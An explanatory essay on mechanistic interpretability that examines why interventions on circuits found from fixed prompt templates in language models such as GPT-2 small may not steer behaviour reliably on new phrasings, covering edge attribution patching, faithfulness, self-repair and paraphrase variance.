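# Why circuit-level interventions may fail to steer model behaviour on unseen prompt templates

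## Circuits, prompt templates and interventions

Mechanistic interpretability is a field of AI research that explains a neural network's behaviour in terms of the computations inside it. Much of its work on language models, which are networks trained to predict the next word of a text, concerns circuits. A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that researchers think carries out one task, such as choosing between "is" and "are". Researchers find circuits by running the model on sample prompts. They look for them partly because changing the parts that carry out a task might change the model's behaviour on it.

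The sample prompts usually come from a few fixed sentence frames, called templates, while people who use a model phrase the same task however they like. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, argue that nobody can reliably predict what a change to a circuit will do on a template that wasn't used to find the circuit. Other experiments suggest that some changes carry over quite well to new templates. Much of the dispute depends on how researchers find a circuit and what they alter when they intervene on it.

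### Heads, neurons and edges

Nearly all current language models are transformers. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard description of how they work. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. Each vector then passes through a stack of layers, and every layer adds something to it. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream.

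Attention heads and multilayer perceptron (MLP) neurons both read from the stream and write back to it. A head moves information from one token to another. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, divide a head's weights into those that determine which earlier tokens it draws on and those that determine what it copies from them. A neuron works on one token at a time. The better the stream matches the pattern in the neuron's incoming weights, the more strongly the neuron adds the vector in its outgoing weights. After the last layer, the model converts the stream at the final token into a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and then converts the logits into probabilities.

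According to Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, any mechanism that correctly continues "The keys to the cabinet" must register at "keys" that the subject is plural, carry that information to "cabinet", where the model predicts the next word, and favour "are" over "is" there. Neurons can perform the first and third steps, but only attention can carry the information from "keys" to "cabinet".

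Because components add their outputs to a shared stream, the input to any component is the sum of everything that earlier components wrote. Each term in that sum arrives through an edge, which connects one component's output to another's input. Changing a single edge changes what one receiver gets from one sender, while every other receiver still gets the sender's original output. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, count 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with twelve layers of twelve heads each. Circuit researchers keep using this model largely because it is tiny by present standards. Many circuits are sets of edges, but others are sets of heads or single neurons, so "the circuit for a task" can mean different things in different papers.

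### Two tasks and their templates

Much of the evidence comes from two small language tasks. In the agreement task, the model is given the start of a sentence and must continue it with a verb that matches the subject in number. "The keys on the cabinet" should be followed by "are", and "The key on the cabinet" by "is". A model that matched the verb to the nearest noun, "cabinet", would get the plural case wrong.

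The second task is indirect object identification, or IOI. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) built it from unfinished sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...", where the right continuation is "Mary". GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher score than the wrong one on 99.3% of 100,000 prompts. Wang and colleagues attributed most of this behaviour to 26 attention heads. Some of them detect the repeated name, some direct attention away from it, and some copy the remaining name.

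A template is fixed text with slots. One IOI template that Wu and colleagues use is "Then, [A] and [B] went to the [PLACE]. [B] gave a [OBJECT] to". With a hundred names, twenty places and twenty objects, it yields 100 × 99 × 20 × 20 prompts, nearly four million, all with the same words in the same positions outside the slots. Another template for the same task describes a long argument between A and B, followed by "and afterwards [B] said to". It contains no place, object or act of giving.

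Agreement templates differ more in structure. Wu and colleagues list fifteen numbered frames, each in a singular and a plural version. The shortest is "The [noun]". In "The [noun] next to the [nouns]", the subject comes early and a distractor follows it. In "The [nouns] said the [noun]", the last noun decides the verb and the earlier one is the distractor. People group these frames into one task because they apply one rule to all of them. It is an empirical question whether a model computes the answer in the same way for every frame.

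### How researchers find a circuit

The search starts from pairs of prompts, one clean and one corrupted, that differ in the detail that decides the answer, such as "The book on the table" and "The books on the table". For IOI, Hanna and colleagues replace the second "John" with a third name, such as "Sally", which makes "Mary" and "John" about equally likely.

An output metric then reduces the model's answer to one number. For subject-verb agreement, this is usually a difference in probability. If the clean subject is singular, the metric is the total probability of singular verbs minus that of plural verbs. It is positive when the clean answer is more probable and negative when it is less probable. When the right and wrong answers are single tokens, as with names, researchers tend to use the difference between their logits.

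The choice of prompt pair limits what the search can find. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give the example of "Angela Merkel is the leader of" paired with "Joe Biden is the leader of". Comparing these prompts reveals components that respond to the person but misses any component that makes the answer a country, because that component does the same thing on both prompts. They also caution more generally that patching results hold only for the distribution of prompts used to obtain them.

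Patching is the basic measurement. The experimenter runs the model on the corrupted prompt and saves its activations, the numbers each component outputs. She then runs the model on the clean prompt, replaces the value passed along one edge with the saved value, and recomputes everything downstream. If the metric on the clean prompt falls from 0.60 to 0.35 after the replacement, the edge accounts for 0.25 on this pair of prompts, whereas if it stays at 0.60, the edge appears to contribute nothing.

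A component may matter even if corrupting it has no effect. Heimersheim and Nanda consider two components, either of which is enough to produce the output. Corrupting one changes nothing because the other still works, but copying the clean activations of either one into a corrupted run would restore the output and show that both matter. When the output requires both components, the reverse holds: corrupting either one breaks the behaviour, while restoring only one has no effect. A patching score therefore depends on the direction of the patch as well as on the component.

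Patching every edge separately takes one run per edge, over thirty thousand for each pair of prompts in GPT-2 small and far more in larger models. Edge attribution patching (EAP) replaces all those runs with an estimate from calculus. For an edge from a sender u to a receiver v,

score = (z′ − z) · ∇L

Here z and z′ are the sender's outputs on the clean and corrupted prompts, and ∇L is the gradient at the receiver's input, which measures how fast the loss L changes as that input changes. The loss is the metric with its sign reversed. The method needs one forward pass on the corrupted prompt and a forward and a backward pass on the clean one to score every edge.

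EAP's estimate can fail where the metric is flat, because the gradient there is zero. Suppose an activation is 4 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, and the metric rises by 0.3 per unit until the activation reaches 2, then levels off. Patching would lower the metric by 0.6, but the slope at 4 is zero, so EAP gives the edge a score of zero and the search drops it. Hanna and colleagues therefore proposed EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), which feeds the model blends of the two prompts and averages the gradients. The average slope between 0 and 4 is 0.15, and multiplying it by the change of 4 gives the correct 0.6. Hanna and colleagues found that five blending steps were enough in practice, and that EAP-IG produced better circuits than EAP in several of their six tasks. Wu and colleagues refine the estimate further with CEAP.

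The description so far covers one pair of prompts. To find a circuit for a task, researchers average each edge's score over hundreds or thousands of pairs, rank the edges by the size of the average, keep a chosen number of the top edges, and prune any that no longer connect to the rest. Hanna and colleagues aimed for circuits that contain 1 to 2% of the model's edges and recover at least 85% of its performance.

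Averaging the scores assumes that one circuit serves the whole task, and it produces a single ranked list of edges whether or not that is true. For example, one edge might score 0.6 on every prompt from one template and 0 on every prompt from another, a second edge might do the reverse, and a third might score 0.35 on both. The averages are 0.3, 0.3 and 0.35. A small circuit would contain only the third edge, which is the less important of the two edges that each template uses. A larger circuit would contain all three, so for any given prompt it would include an edge that does nothing. A reader couldn't tell from either circuit that the prompts came from two templates. Wu and colleagues identify many earlier studies that made this assumption, usually with samples from several templates mixed together.

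Averaging can also hide an edge altogether if the edge raises the metric in some cases and lowers it in others. In *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025) measured this cancellation across token positions within a prompt, using the IOI task in GPT-2 small. They ranked the edges with and without cancellation, and 17.1% of the edges in the top 1% differed between the two rankings. When they applied the same method to different subsets of the data, only 3.9% differed. These figures are for cancellation across positions, but they note that scores can also cancel across prompts.

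### Scoring and comparing circuits

A faithfulness test checks whether the circuit by itself reproduces the model's behaviour. The experimenter runs the model on the clean prompt but holds every edge outside the circuit at the value it had on the corrupted prompt. Only the circuit's edges respond to the clean input. With the metric measured under these conditions,

faithfulness = (circuit's clean metric − corrupted metric) / (full model's clean metric − corrupted metric)

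Suppose the full model scores 0.60 on "The book on the table" and −0.40 on "The books on the table", a difference of 1.00. If the circuit scores 0.45 on the clean prompt, it reproduces 0.85 of that difference, so its faithfulness is 0.85. A circuit with no edges would stay at −0.40 and get 0. A circuit that scored 0.70 would get 1.10, which is as far from the ideal of 1 as 0.90 is. Wang and colleagues had earlier used a somewhat different version of faithfulness, with averages in place of corrupted values. By that measure, their 26 heads achieved 87% of GPT-2 small's performance.

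Faithfulness is a ratio, so it can take extreme values when the full model's output barely differs between the two prompts. If the model's output changes only from 0.03 to 0.05 and the circuit's reaches 0.09, the score is 3, although the two outputs are just 0.04 apart. Wu and colleagues found an agreement prompt whose score was 20 away from the ideal, while most prompts from the same template scored well. They attribute such extremes largely to the small denominator and recommend summing the changes over all prompts before dividing. That seems right for judging a circuit on a large sample, but a good overall score can then hide prompts on which the circuit does poorly.

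Researchers often compare two circuits using the Jaccard index, which is the number of edges the circuits share divided by the number found in either. Two circuits of 100 edges with 40 in common have 160 distinct edges in total, so their index is 40/160, or 0.25. Identical circuits score 1, and circuits with no common edge score 0. Two circuits of equal size that share half their edges score only 0.33. Larger circuits also overlap more by chance. Two random selections of 2% of a model's edges would have an index of about 0.01, and two of 20% about 0.11.

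The index compares lists of edges and doesn't measure what the edges do. Similarly, Hanna and colleagues found that a circuit can overlap heavily with a known reference circuit and still be much less faithful to the model. Earlier work had taken such overlap as proof that a discovery method was sound.

### Testing a circuit and intervening on one

Faithfulness tests and interventions are easy to confuse because both patch activations and both involve a circuit. A faithfulness test fixes everything outside the circuit and lets the circuit run, whereas an intervention changes the circuit and lets the rest of the model run normally. If a circuit has 2% of the model's edges, the test freezes the other 98%, which can still respond to the change during an intervention.

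High faithfulness therefore shows that the circuit can produce the behaviour while the rest of the model is held at corrupted values, but not that the behaviour would disappear without the circuit. When Wang and colleagues disabled all the heads that normally copy the right name to the output, the logit difference dropped by only 5%, because other heads, which they named backup heads, took over the copying. Disabling the original copying heads would not have stopped GPT-2 small from completing IOI sentences, even though those heads were central to a faithful circuit.

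Removing a circuit can also eliminate most of a model's performance on a task. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), deleting the selected edges on the agreement task and keeping the rest cut accuracy to at most 0.89%. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of how models represent whether something is alive, found its circuits with EAP-IG, then ran a separate ablation test because the discovery procedure shows only that a circuit is enough to recover performance. Ablating the twenty highest-ranked edges took faithfulness below 0.1 in every model. Ablating other sets of twenty did no comparable damage, and a search found no strong backup circuit. Backup behaviour therefore needs to be checked case by case.

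Yao and colleagues use two measures that suit interventions better than faithfulness does, because both leave the rest of the model running. Necessity is the share of the behaviour that disappears when they ablate the circuit, which they do by setting its activations to an average. To measure sufficiency, they replace the circuit's activations with those from the paired prompt. Sufficiency is how far this moves the output towards the paired prompt's answer, as a share of the full distance between the two answers. Their metric is the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of the two verb forms.

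Suppose this metric is 3 for "The key to the cabinet" and −3 for "The keys to the cabinet". If ablating the circuit on the singular prompt brings the metric down to 0.6, necessity is (3 − 0.6)/3, or 0.8. If swapping in the plural activations brings it to −1.5, sufficiency is (3 + 1.5)/6, or 0.75. Here "sufficient" means that changing the circuit alone is enough to move the answer, which is what matters for steering. Other researchers use the word for circuits that pass a faithfulness test.

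The average used for ablation also depends on the template. Wang and colleagues compute it separately for each template, because the same position can hold a noun in one and a verb in another, and averaging over both would blur the grammatical information. Yao and colleagues likewise compute new averages when they test their circuit on other sentence types. This is sound experimental practice, but it gives the intervention a small advantage it would lack in ordinary use, where there is no labelled set of similar prompts to average over.

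### Kinds of intervention

The survey by Zhang and colleagues collects more than 200 papers on locating and changing the inner parts of language models. The changes fall into a few kinds:

- Ablation sets a component's activation to zero or to an average. In one case in the survey, zeroing neurons specific to Chinese made a model switch its output to English.
- Scaling multiplies an activation by a chosen factor, so that the component contributes more or less than it otherwise would. Researchers have turned down neurons linked to toxic text in this way.
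- Swapping replaces an activation with its value from another prompt. It is the same operation as patching, with control as the aim instead of measurement. Inserting a "male" activation into a model's representation of a patient changed "Ms." to "Mr." in the text, and it also changed the model's assessment of the patient's depression risk from yes to no.
- Adding a direction means adding a fixed vector, the steering direction, to the model's activations in order to push the output towards some behaviour.
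- Editing weights changes the model itself, ideally only in the parts that matter for the task.

An experimenter can ablate, scale or swap a single edge or a whole circuit. Experimenters often add a steering direction to the residual stream as a whole, where every later component can read it, so steering need not involve a circuit. These interventions last only as long as someone applies them, whereas a weight edit stays in place for every later prompt, including those for which nobody intended it.

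Zhang and colleagues judge that weight edits are usually more robust to variation in prompts than interventions made while the model runs. They add that a weight edit's success depends on having located the right parts of the model. Their comparison grades weight edits "high" in strength and "low" in side effects, and the other methods "moderate" in both. The grades do not come from a common experiment, so they are best taken as experienced opinion.

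## The argument, and how an intervention can fail on a new phrasing

The case that Wu and colleagues make against steering through circuits rests on three premises. They don't number them, and they leave the second unstated, but the argument needs it:

1. A model uses different circuits for different templates of the same task.
2. An intervention works only on prompts for which the model uses the circuit that was changed.
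3. Nobody can list every template in which people might put a task.

Therefore, no circuit found from sample prompts covers the whole task, and nobody can reliably predict what changing such a circuit will do on an unseen template. The first conclusion needs only premises 1 and 3, while the second also needs premise 2.

Wu and colleagues state their conclusion more strongly in some places than in others. In their abstract for ICML, a machine learning conference, they call it "impossible" to find a comprehensive circuit that explains and controls a model's behaviour on a task. In the preprint's abstract, they write that this "may be challenging". In the preprint's introduction, they call comprehensive task circuits "infeasible", but later they claim only that intervening on circuits found from samples doesn't guarantee reliable behaviour on unseen templates.

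"Impossible" is a stronger claim than the premises support. The whole model is a circuit that is perfectly faithful on every template, so the claim has to be about small circuits, and countless templates might still share a handful of those. "No guarantee" is much easier to defend, because a few failures on new templates are enough to establish it. The important claim for steering is the intermediate one, that nobody can reliably predict the outcome, and it depends heavily on premise 2.

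### Four outcomes on a new template

An intervention that worked on one template can fail on another in four ways. It can have no effect, a weaker effect or a reversed effect, and it can damage behaviour unrelated to the task.

In a hypothetical model, two paths affect the choice of verb. The correct verb's logit minus the wrong verb's logit is the sum of the two paths' contributions.

| | Path 1 | Path 2 | Lead | Lead after ablating path 1 |
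|---|---|---|---|---|
| Template A | 2.5 | 0.5 | 3.0 | 0.5 |
| Template B | −0.4 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 2.0 |

A researcher who has only template A will conclude that path 1 carries the task, since ablating it removes five sixths of the lead. But on template B the same ablation raises the lead by a quarter. Doubling path 1's output to strengthen the behaviour also fails on B, where it lowers the lead to 1.2, although it raises the lead on A to 5.5. Testing the ablation on an equal mix of the two templates would hide this difference, because the average lead would fall from 2.3 to 1.25, as if the ablation removed about half the lead on each template.

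Changing one number in the table gives the milder failures. If path 1 contributed nothing on template B, ablating it there would have no effect. If it contributed 0.8, ablating it would reduce the lead from 2.8 to 2.0, as intended, but by much less than on A.

The table doesn't show damage to other behaviour, because the lead compares only two answers. Path 1 might also help the model close brackets or recall dates, and intervening on it could harm those abilities. Such damage can occur alongside any of the other three outcomes, or when the intervention works as intended on the task.

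A reversal is probably the worst of the three results on the task itself, since the intervention then strengthens what it was meant to suppress. Wu and colleagues report a reversal between two agreement prompts in GPT-2 small.

### When other components make up for the change

The table assumes that path 2 contributes the same amount whether or not path 1 is there. This is often false in real models. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) studied a 7-billion-parameter language model on 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as the sport a named athlete plays. The researchers replaced one attention layer's output with that layer's output from other prompts and measured how each later layer's contribution to the answer changed.

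A later attention layer contributed more than before, and late MLP layers, which normally lower the logit of the model's top answer, lowered it less. For ablations in the middle of the network, these changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit. McGrath and colleagues named the attention layer's increased contribution the Hydra effect, and researchers call this kind of compensation self-repair. With 70% compensation, ablating path 1 on template A would leave a lead of 2.25 instead of 0.5.

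Individual heads can take over a role too, as the backup heads in the IOI task do. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that ablating the three main copying heads in GPT-2 small changes the right name's lead, originally 2.57, by only 0.28. Ablating them together with eight backup heads does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the separate effects.

Gong and colleagues also tested whether standard methods can find these backups in advance. They ranked heads by various importance scores and calculated how often a true backup ranked above another head, where chance is 50%. EAP-IG, the scoring method behind many published circuits, scored 58%. Their own method, which compares the effect of removing a head when the three copying heads are present with the effect when they are gone, scored 94%. EAP-IG did poorly because it searches the intact model, where a backup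 that does nothing looks just like an irrelevant head.

When Gong and colleagues removed other sets of three heads, causing similar damage, their method identified the same eight backups no better than chance. Which heads compensate therefore depends on which heads are missing. If the model relies on different heads for a new template, a researcher can't assume that the backups she found on the old one will matter there.

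Self-repair can explain why an intervention works on one template and fails on another only if the amount of compensation varies between templates. If compensation were the same everywhere, it would weaken the intervention on the original template too, and the researcher would see that and allow for it when predicting the effect on a new one.

Rushing and Nanda (2024) found in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* that self-repair varies a great deal. They ablated single heads in several families of models on ordinary text and measured self-repair as the difference between a head's direct contribution to the correct token's logit and the drop in that logit when the head was removed. If a head contributes 0.5 and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.3. For the same head, self-repair ranged from almost nothing on some tokens to more than the head's whole contribution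 on others, where removing a head that had been helping raised the correct token's logit.

Part of the reason is that the model divides the residual stream by a factor proportional to the stream's length before converting it into logits. Removing a head usually shortens the stream, so the model divides by less and every remaining contribution grows. Suppose the correct token's logit is 10, a head supplies 0.15 of it, and removing the head makes everything else 2% larger. The new logit is 9.85 × 1.02, or about 10.05, higher than before. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling might account for 30% of self-repair. They trace another part to small sets of neurons that differ from prompt to prompt. Their prompts were general text, not rephrasings of one task, so two templates for the agreement task might vary less than this. But overcorrection can reverse the effect of removing a head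 without any component changing its role.

Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair is noisy and unlikely to have a single explanation. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) disagree in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*. They argue that components they call counterweights oppose the signal all the time, and that an ablation only removes what the counterweights were opposing, without switching anything on.

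They tested this in four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters that judged statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the effect on the verdict. Ahmad and colleagues changed those neurons by graded amounts, on a scale where +1 is the neuron's normal value, 0 is the midpoint between its values for the true and the false version of a statement, and −1 is its value for the opposite version. They then measured how much each later component contributed to the correct verdict:

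contribution = own + γ × dose

The dose is the position on that scale, "own" is what the component contributes at dose 0, and γ is fixed for each component. A component with a negative γ is a counterweight. Of 81 later components, 68 had a γ reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. Lines fitted at three doses also predicted the contributions at doses in between fairly well.

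This account may be easier to reconcile with backup heads than it first appears. A component whose own contribution is 0.5 and whose γ is −0.5 contributes nothing at dose +1 and 0.5 at dose 0. In an ablation experiment, it would seem inactive at first and then active, although it follows the same line throughout. In the IOI task in GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads that Ahmad and colleagues could test follow the line, and all seven are counterweights.

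*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) attributes self-repair to the rescaling of the residual stream, the response of heads that suppress copying, and the response of everything else. With ten heads ablated in GPT-2 XL, the last group supplied 0.51 of the 0.97 logits of repair. That doesn't decide between backups that switch on and counterweights that were already there, because both would fall into the same group. Compensation also appeared when the heads stayed active but their weights were stored at lower precision, so interventions gentler than ablation don't necessarily avoid it.

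The choice between these accounts matters because, if compensation follows fixed lines, a researcher might be able to estimate it before trying an intervention on a new template. Ahmad and colleagues can already rank components by the size of γ from the model's weights alone, with correlations of 0.55 to 0.82. But they cannot yet use the weights to predict its sign, which determines whether a component opposes or reinforces the signal.

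Their scale also shows a simpler way an ablation can fail. Suppose a neuron outputs 6 after a singular subject and 2 after a plural one on template A, and 2 and −2 on template B. On B, zero is the midpoint (dose 0), so setting the neuron to zero removes the information about number. On A, the midpoint is 4, so zero is at dose −2, beyond the plural value, and the same ablation pushes a singular prompt towards the wrong answer.

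Setting the neuron to its average is no safer. If the researcher sets it to 4, its average on template A, the dose on a singular prompt from B is +2, which strengthens the answer she was trying to weaken. These numbers are invented, and Ahmad and colleagues did not test rephrasings, but the arithmetic applies to any neuron whose normal range shifts between templates.

### When the relevant word sits somewhere else

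An intervention may also act on the right component at the wrong token. Suppose a researcher finds that, on "The [noun]", swapping one head's activation at the second word flips the verb. In "The teachers said the parent", the second word is a distractor and the fifth determines the verb, so the same swap changes information that should not affect the verb. If "teachers" pulls the verb towards the plural, ablating its number information would remove that pull and increase the correct verb's lead.

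Applying the change at every token avoids having to choose a position, but the same edge may help at one token and hurt at another. Haklay and colleagues point out that automatic methods usually overlook this and treat an edge as equally relevant at every position. Suppose an edge adds 0.8 to the correct answer's lead at the subject and subtracts 0.5 at each distractor. It contributes 0.3 overall on a template with one distractor and −0.2 on a template with two. Ablating it everywhere would weaken the behaviour on the shorter template and strengthen it on the longer one, even though the edge does the same thing at each kind of word in both.

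Summing over positions can also favour the wrong edges, because an edge with a small effect at many tokens can outrank one with a large effect at a single token. When Haklay and colleagues ranked edges in the IOI task by their largest effect at any position instead of by the sum of their effect sizes, 17.5% of the top 1% of edges changed, compared with 3.6% when they used the same method on different subsets of the data. A circuit found by summing may therefore leave out the edge that a precise intervention would need.

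Haklay and colleagues' remedy is to label stretches of text by role. In "The war lasted from 1453 to 14" and its variants, "war" and "Black Plague" both count as the subject, however many tokens each takes up, and the search scores an edge separately for each role. On three tasks, this gave smaller circuits for the same faithfulness. An intervention aimed at "the subject" should carry over to new templates better than one aimed at "the second token", but they tested only how well the method finds circuits, not whether interventions transfer. The labels must also appear in the same order in every prompt, so the method can't pool all the templates in the agreement task, where some put the deciding noun before the distractor and others put it after.

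### When a component serves several tasks

An intervention can damage other behaviour even without any difference between templates, if the component it changes has more than one function. Ahmad and colleagues cite earlier work by McDougall and others on a head in GPT-2 small that suppresses whatever token the model is currently predicting. In the IOI task, the head suppresses the name the model is about to give, but it does the same to predictions of every other sort. Ablating it to make GPT-2 small more confident about names would also change the model's confidence in many other predictions.

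The metrics researchers use on a task won't show such damage. If an intervention lowers the logits for "Mary" and "John" by five each, the difference between them stays the same, but some other word may now have a higher logit than either.

Wu and colleagues offer indirect evidence that tasks share components. They examined small coding models trained with most of their weights at zero, and compared the circuits for closing a string with the matching quotation mark and for continuing correctly after "else" or "elif". As the models became sparser, circuits for the two tasks came to overlap about as much as circuits for different templates of the quotation task. A change to the shared edges would therefore alter both circuits. Overlap alone doesn't show how much harm the change would do, since a shared edge can matter far more to one task than to the other.

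The medical example in Zhang and colleagues' survey is more direct, because the swap that changed the patient's title also changed the assessed risk of depression.

### Where premise 2 is too strong

Backup heads show that an intervention can fail even when the model uses the changed circuit. This is consistent with Premise 2, under which using the circuit is necessary for success but may not be sufficient. But Premise 2 isn't quite true, because an intervention can also succeed when the model uses a different circuit that shares the part the researcher changes.

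*Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues, 2024) tests GPT-2 small on prompts where the IOI circuit's usual procedure, discarding the repeated name and copying the other, should fail. One prompt inserts "Mary was happy" between the trip to the store and John's gift of a drink, so that both names occur twice. The model still prefers "Mary" about 89% of the time. Nainani and colleagues then searched for new circuits on these prompts and on a version that mentions Mary three times. Both new circuits used every head in the original circuit, with edge overlaps of 92% and 85%. The differences were extra edges from the added words.

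An intervention on the heads that copy the name would probably have some of the intended effect here, because the model still relies on those heads. Under a strict reading of premise 2, though, the model uses a different circuit and the intervention should fail. Nainani and colleagues didn't test this. Their variants also keep the original sentence and insert a few words, which is a smaller change than most of those in the agreement task.

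Nainani and colleagues ran the original circuit on the new prompts, with everything outside the circuit held fixed. The circuit gave the right name a lead of 2.72, compared with 2.12 for the full model. On the version with three mentions, the leads were 3.17 and 1.23. They traced the circuit's advantage to the test itself. Freezing the other paths meant that only the second "John" could reach the heads that detect repeated names, so those heads always marked "John" as the name to avoid. In the full model, they also receive the repeated "Mary". A circuit can therefore score very well on a new template because of an effect that doesn't occur in the full model, so its score is poor evidence that changing the circuit would work there.

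Changing an attention head's output may carry over to a new phrasing better than changing an edge into that head. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) compares IOI prompts that begin "Mary and John" with prompts that begin "John and Mary", where John is the repeated name in both. GPT-2 uses different circuits for the two orders, but one head, the ninth in layer nine, can perform the same function in both while receiving different signals. Changing an edge that carries one of those signals should mostly affect one order, while changing the head's output should affect both. However, every later component that reads the residual stream also receives the head's output, so changing it is more likely to cause side effects.

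Wu and colleagues suggest that researchers use the similarity between template circuits as a rough measure of how confident to be in an intervention. This makes premise 2 a matter of degree, which is more plausible than the strict version. But an intervention's effect can reverse even when similarity is high. Circuit searches commonly rank edges by the absolute size of their scores, so in the invented example, a circuit large enough to include both paths would include them on either template. The two circuits would be identical, with a Jaccard index of 1, but ablating path 1 would still lower the lead on template A and raise it on template B. To predict the result on a new template, a researcher has to know how much the changed part contributes there, in which direction, and how the rest of the model responds.

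## Evidence that different phrasings use different circuits

Premise 1 is the empirical claim that a model uses different circuits for different templates of the same task. Finding a different circuit on each of two templates doesn't establish this, because two circuits found on the same template may also differ. Wu and colleagues distinguish three easily confused kinds of variation.

Resampling variance is how much a circuit's edges change when researchers draw a new batch of prompts of the same kind. Rephrasing variance is how much they change when researchers reword the prompts. Sample-wise variance is how much a circuit's score varies from prompt to prompt. A circuit with good overall faithfulness can score very badly on individual prompts.

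Only rephrasing variance is direct evidence on whether different phrasings use different circuits, and it is hard to interpret without a baseline from batches of the same template. A Jaccard index of 0.4 between circuits from two templates is good evidence of a template effect if circuits from two batches of one template have an index of 0.9, but it is no evidence if that index is also 0.4.

Wu and colleagues consider sample-wise variance mostly harmless, since the extreme scores come largely from dividing by a small output change. Faithfulness varied greatly even when they found a separate circuit for every prompt, so the variance isn't due only to averaging edge scores over many prompts, which suits some prompts better than others. On one agreement prompt, unfaithfulness (the distance between faithfulness and its ideal value of 1) was 0.267 with 31 edges and rose to around 80 as they added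 more.

Edge scores are also more evenly spread on prompts where the output changes little. As the model's response gets stronger, the most important edges contribute much more and the minor ones only a little more, a pattern that Wu and colleagues call selective contribution scaling. For instance, the top hundred edges might contribute 0.8 in total and the rest 0.2 on a prompt with a strong response, while each group contributes 0.15 on a prompt with a weak one. A circuit made of the top hundred edges would account for 80% of the response on the first prompt but only half on the second. Circuits found on single prompts are therefore probably less reliable when the model's response is weak.

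### Resampling compared with rephrasing

In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Peyrard and Portet (2025) measured both resampling and rephrasing variance for EAP-IG. They used GPT-2 small, Meta's billion-parameter Llama-3.2-1B, and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a version trained further to follow instructions. The tasks were agreement, IOI and greater-than. In greater-than, the model has to complete a sentence such as "The plan lasted from the year 1142 to the year 11" so that the second year is later than the first.

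The researchers varied the prompts by bootstrap resampling, by generating new datasets of the same kind, and by replacing the prompts with paraphrases. Bootstrap resampling draws prompts at random from the original dataset and allows repeats, so each sample leaves out about 37% of the prompts and includes others more than once. The researchers ran EAP-IG on each whole dataset and compared the resulting circuits in pairs.

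Wu and colleagues cite this work for the finding that paraphrasing can produce dramatically different circuits. On average, though, paraphrasing gave the most similar circuits of the three, with a mean Jaccard index of 0.799, against 0.790 for new datasets and 0.561 for bootstrap samples. Méloux and colleagues did not paraphrase the agreement prompts, so these averages cover different sets of tasks. Their figures for the five combinations of model and task with results for all three methods are:

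| Model and task | Bootstrap samples | New datasets | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, IOI | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, IOI | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, greater-than | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, greater-than | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| Mean | 0.43 | 0.75 | 0.80 |

Two circuits of equal size with an index of 0.80 share about 89% of their edges. With an index of 0.43, they share 60%.

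The bootstrap column is hard to interpret. A bootstrap sample is meant to imitate the effect of collecting new data, so the first two columns should be roughly similar, but they aren't. For IOI in Llama-3.2-1B, the circuits also disagreed with the full model's prediction on 66% of prompts in the bootstrap runs, but on only 15% with new datasets and 16% with paraphrases. Resampling alone is unlikely to cause such a large gap, so the runs may have differed in some other way, such as the source or size of the dataset. The new datasets look like the fairer baseline. Compared with them, paraphrasing added no instability on average, though in one case it lowered the index from 0.74 to 0.64.

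This is only weak evidence against premise 1, because each circuit in the comparison is an average over a whole dataset. If each paraphrased dataset mixed several wordings, the averages could stay the same even if the model used a different circuit for each wording.

The circuits are also tiny. Méloux and colleagues start from the 30 edges with the highest scores and add more only until some path connects the input to the output. With their usual settings, this gave circuits of 7 to 25 edges in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. At that size, a single edge can change the index considerably. For example, two seven-edge circuits that differ in one edge have an index of only 0.75. Méloux and colleagues tentatively propose calling a circuit stable only if its mean index under bootstrap resampling is above 0.8. The only circuit in their tables that passes is the one for agreement in GPT-2 small, which has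 an index of 1.00, probably because it consists of a single edge.

The settings a researcher chooses for a circuit-finding method can change the circuit more than paraphrasing the prompts does. On the greater-than task in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, two versions of EAP-IG, which differed in how they combined scores and what they patched in, found circuits of 10 and 28 edges on the same prompts. The circuits had a Jaccard index of 0.086, which works out to three shared edges.

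### CEAP and the noise in edge scores

Some of this instability comes from the way researchers estimate an edge's importance. Méloux and colleagues measured the effects of edges in GPT-2 small exactly, by patching them one at a time, and found that the standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts was about half its mean. With EAP's estimates, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. So an edge's importance does differ from prompt to prompt, but the estimate adds substantial error.

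Wu and colleagues designed conductance-based EAP, or CEAP, to reduce the error. Like EAP-IG, it takes the gradient of the metric at each of K equal steps between the two prompts. The two methods weight those gradients differently:

EAP-IG score = (total change in activation / K) × (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_K)

CEAP score = g₁d₁ + g₂d₂ + … + g_K d_K

Here g is the gradient at a given step, and d is how far the activation moved in that step. EAP-IG weights every gradient equally, as though the activation moved the same distance each time. But because networks are non-linear, an activation may hardly move in one step and move a lot in the next.

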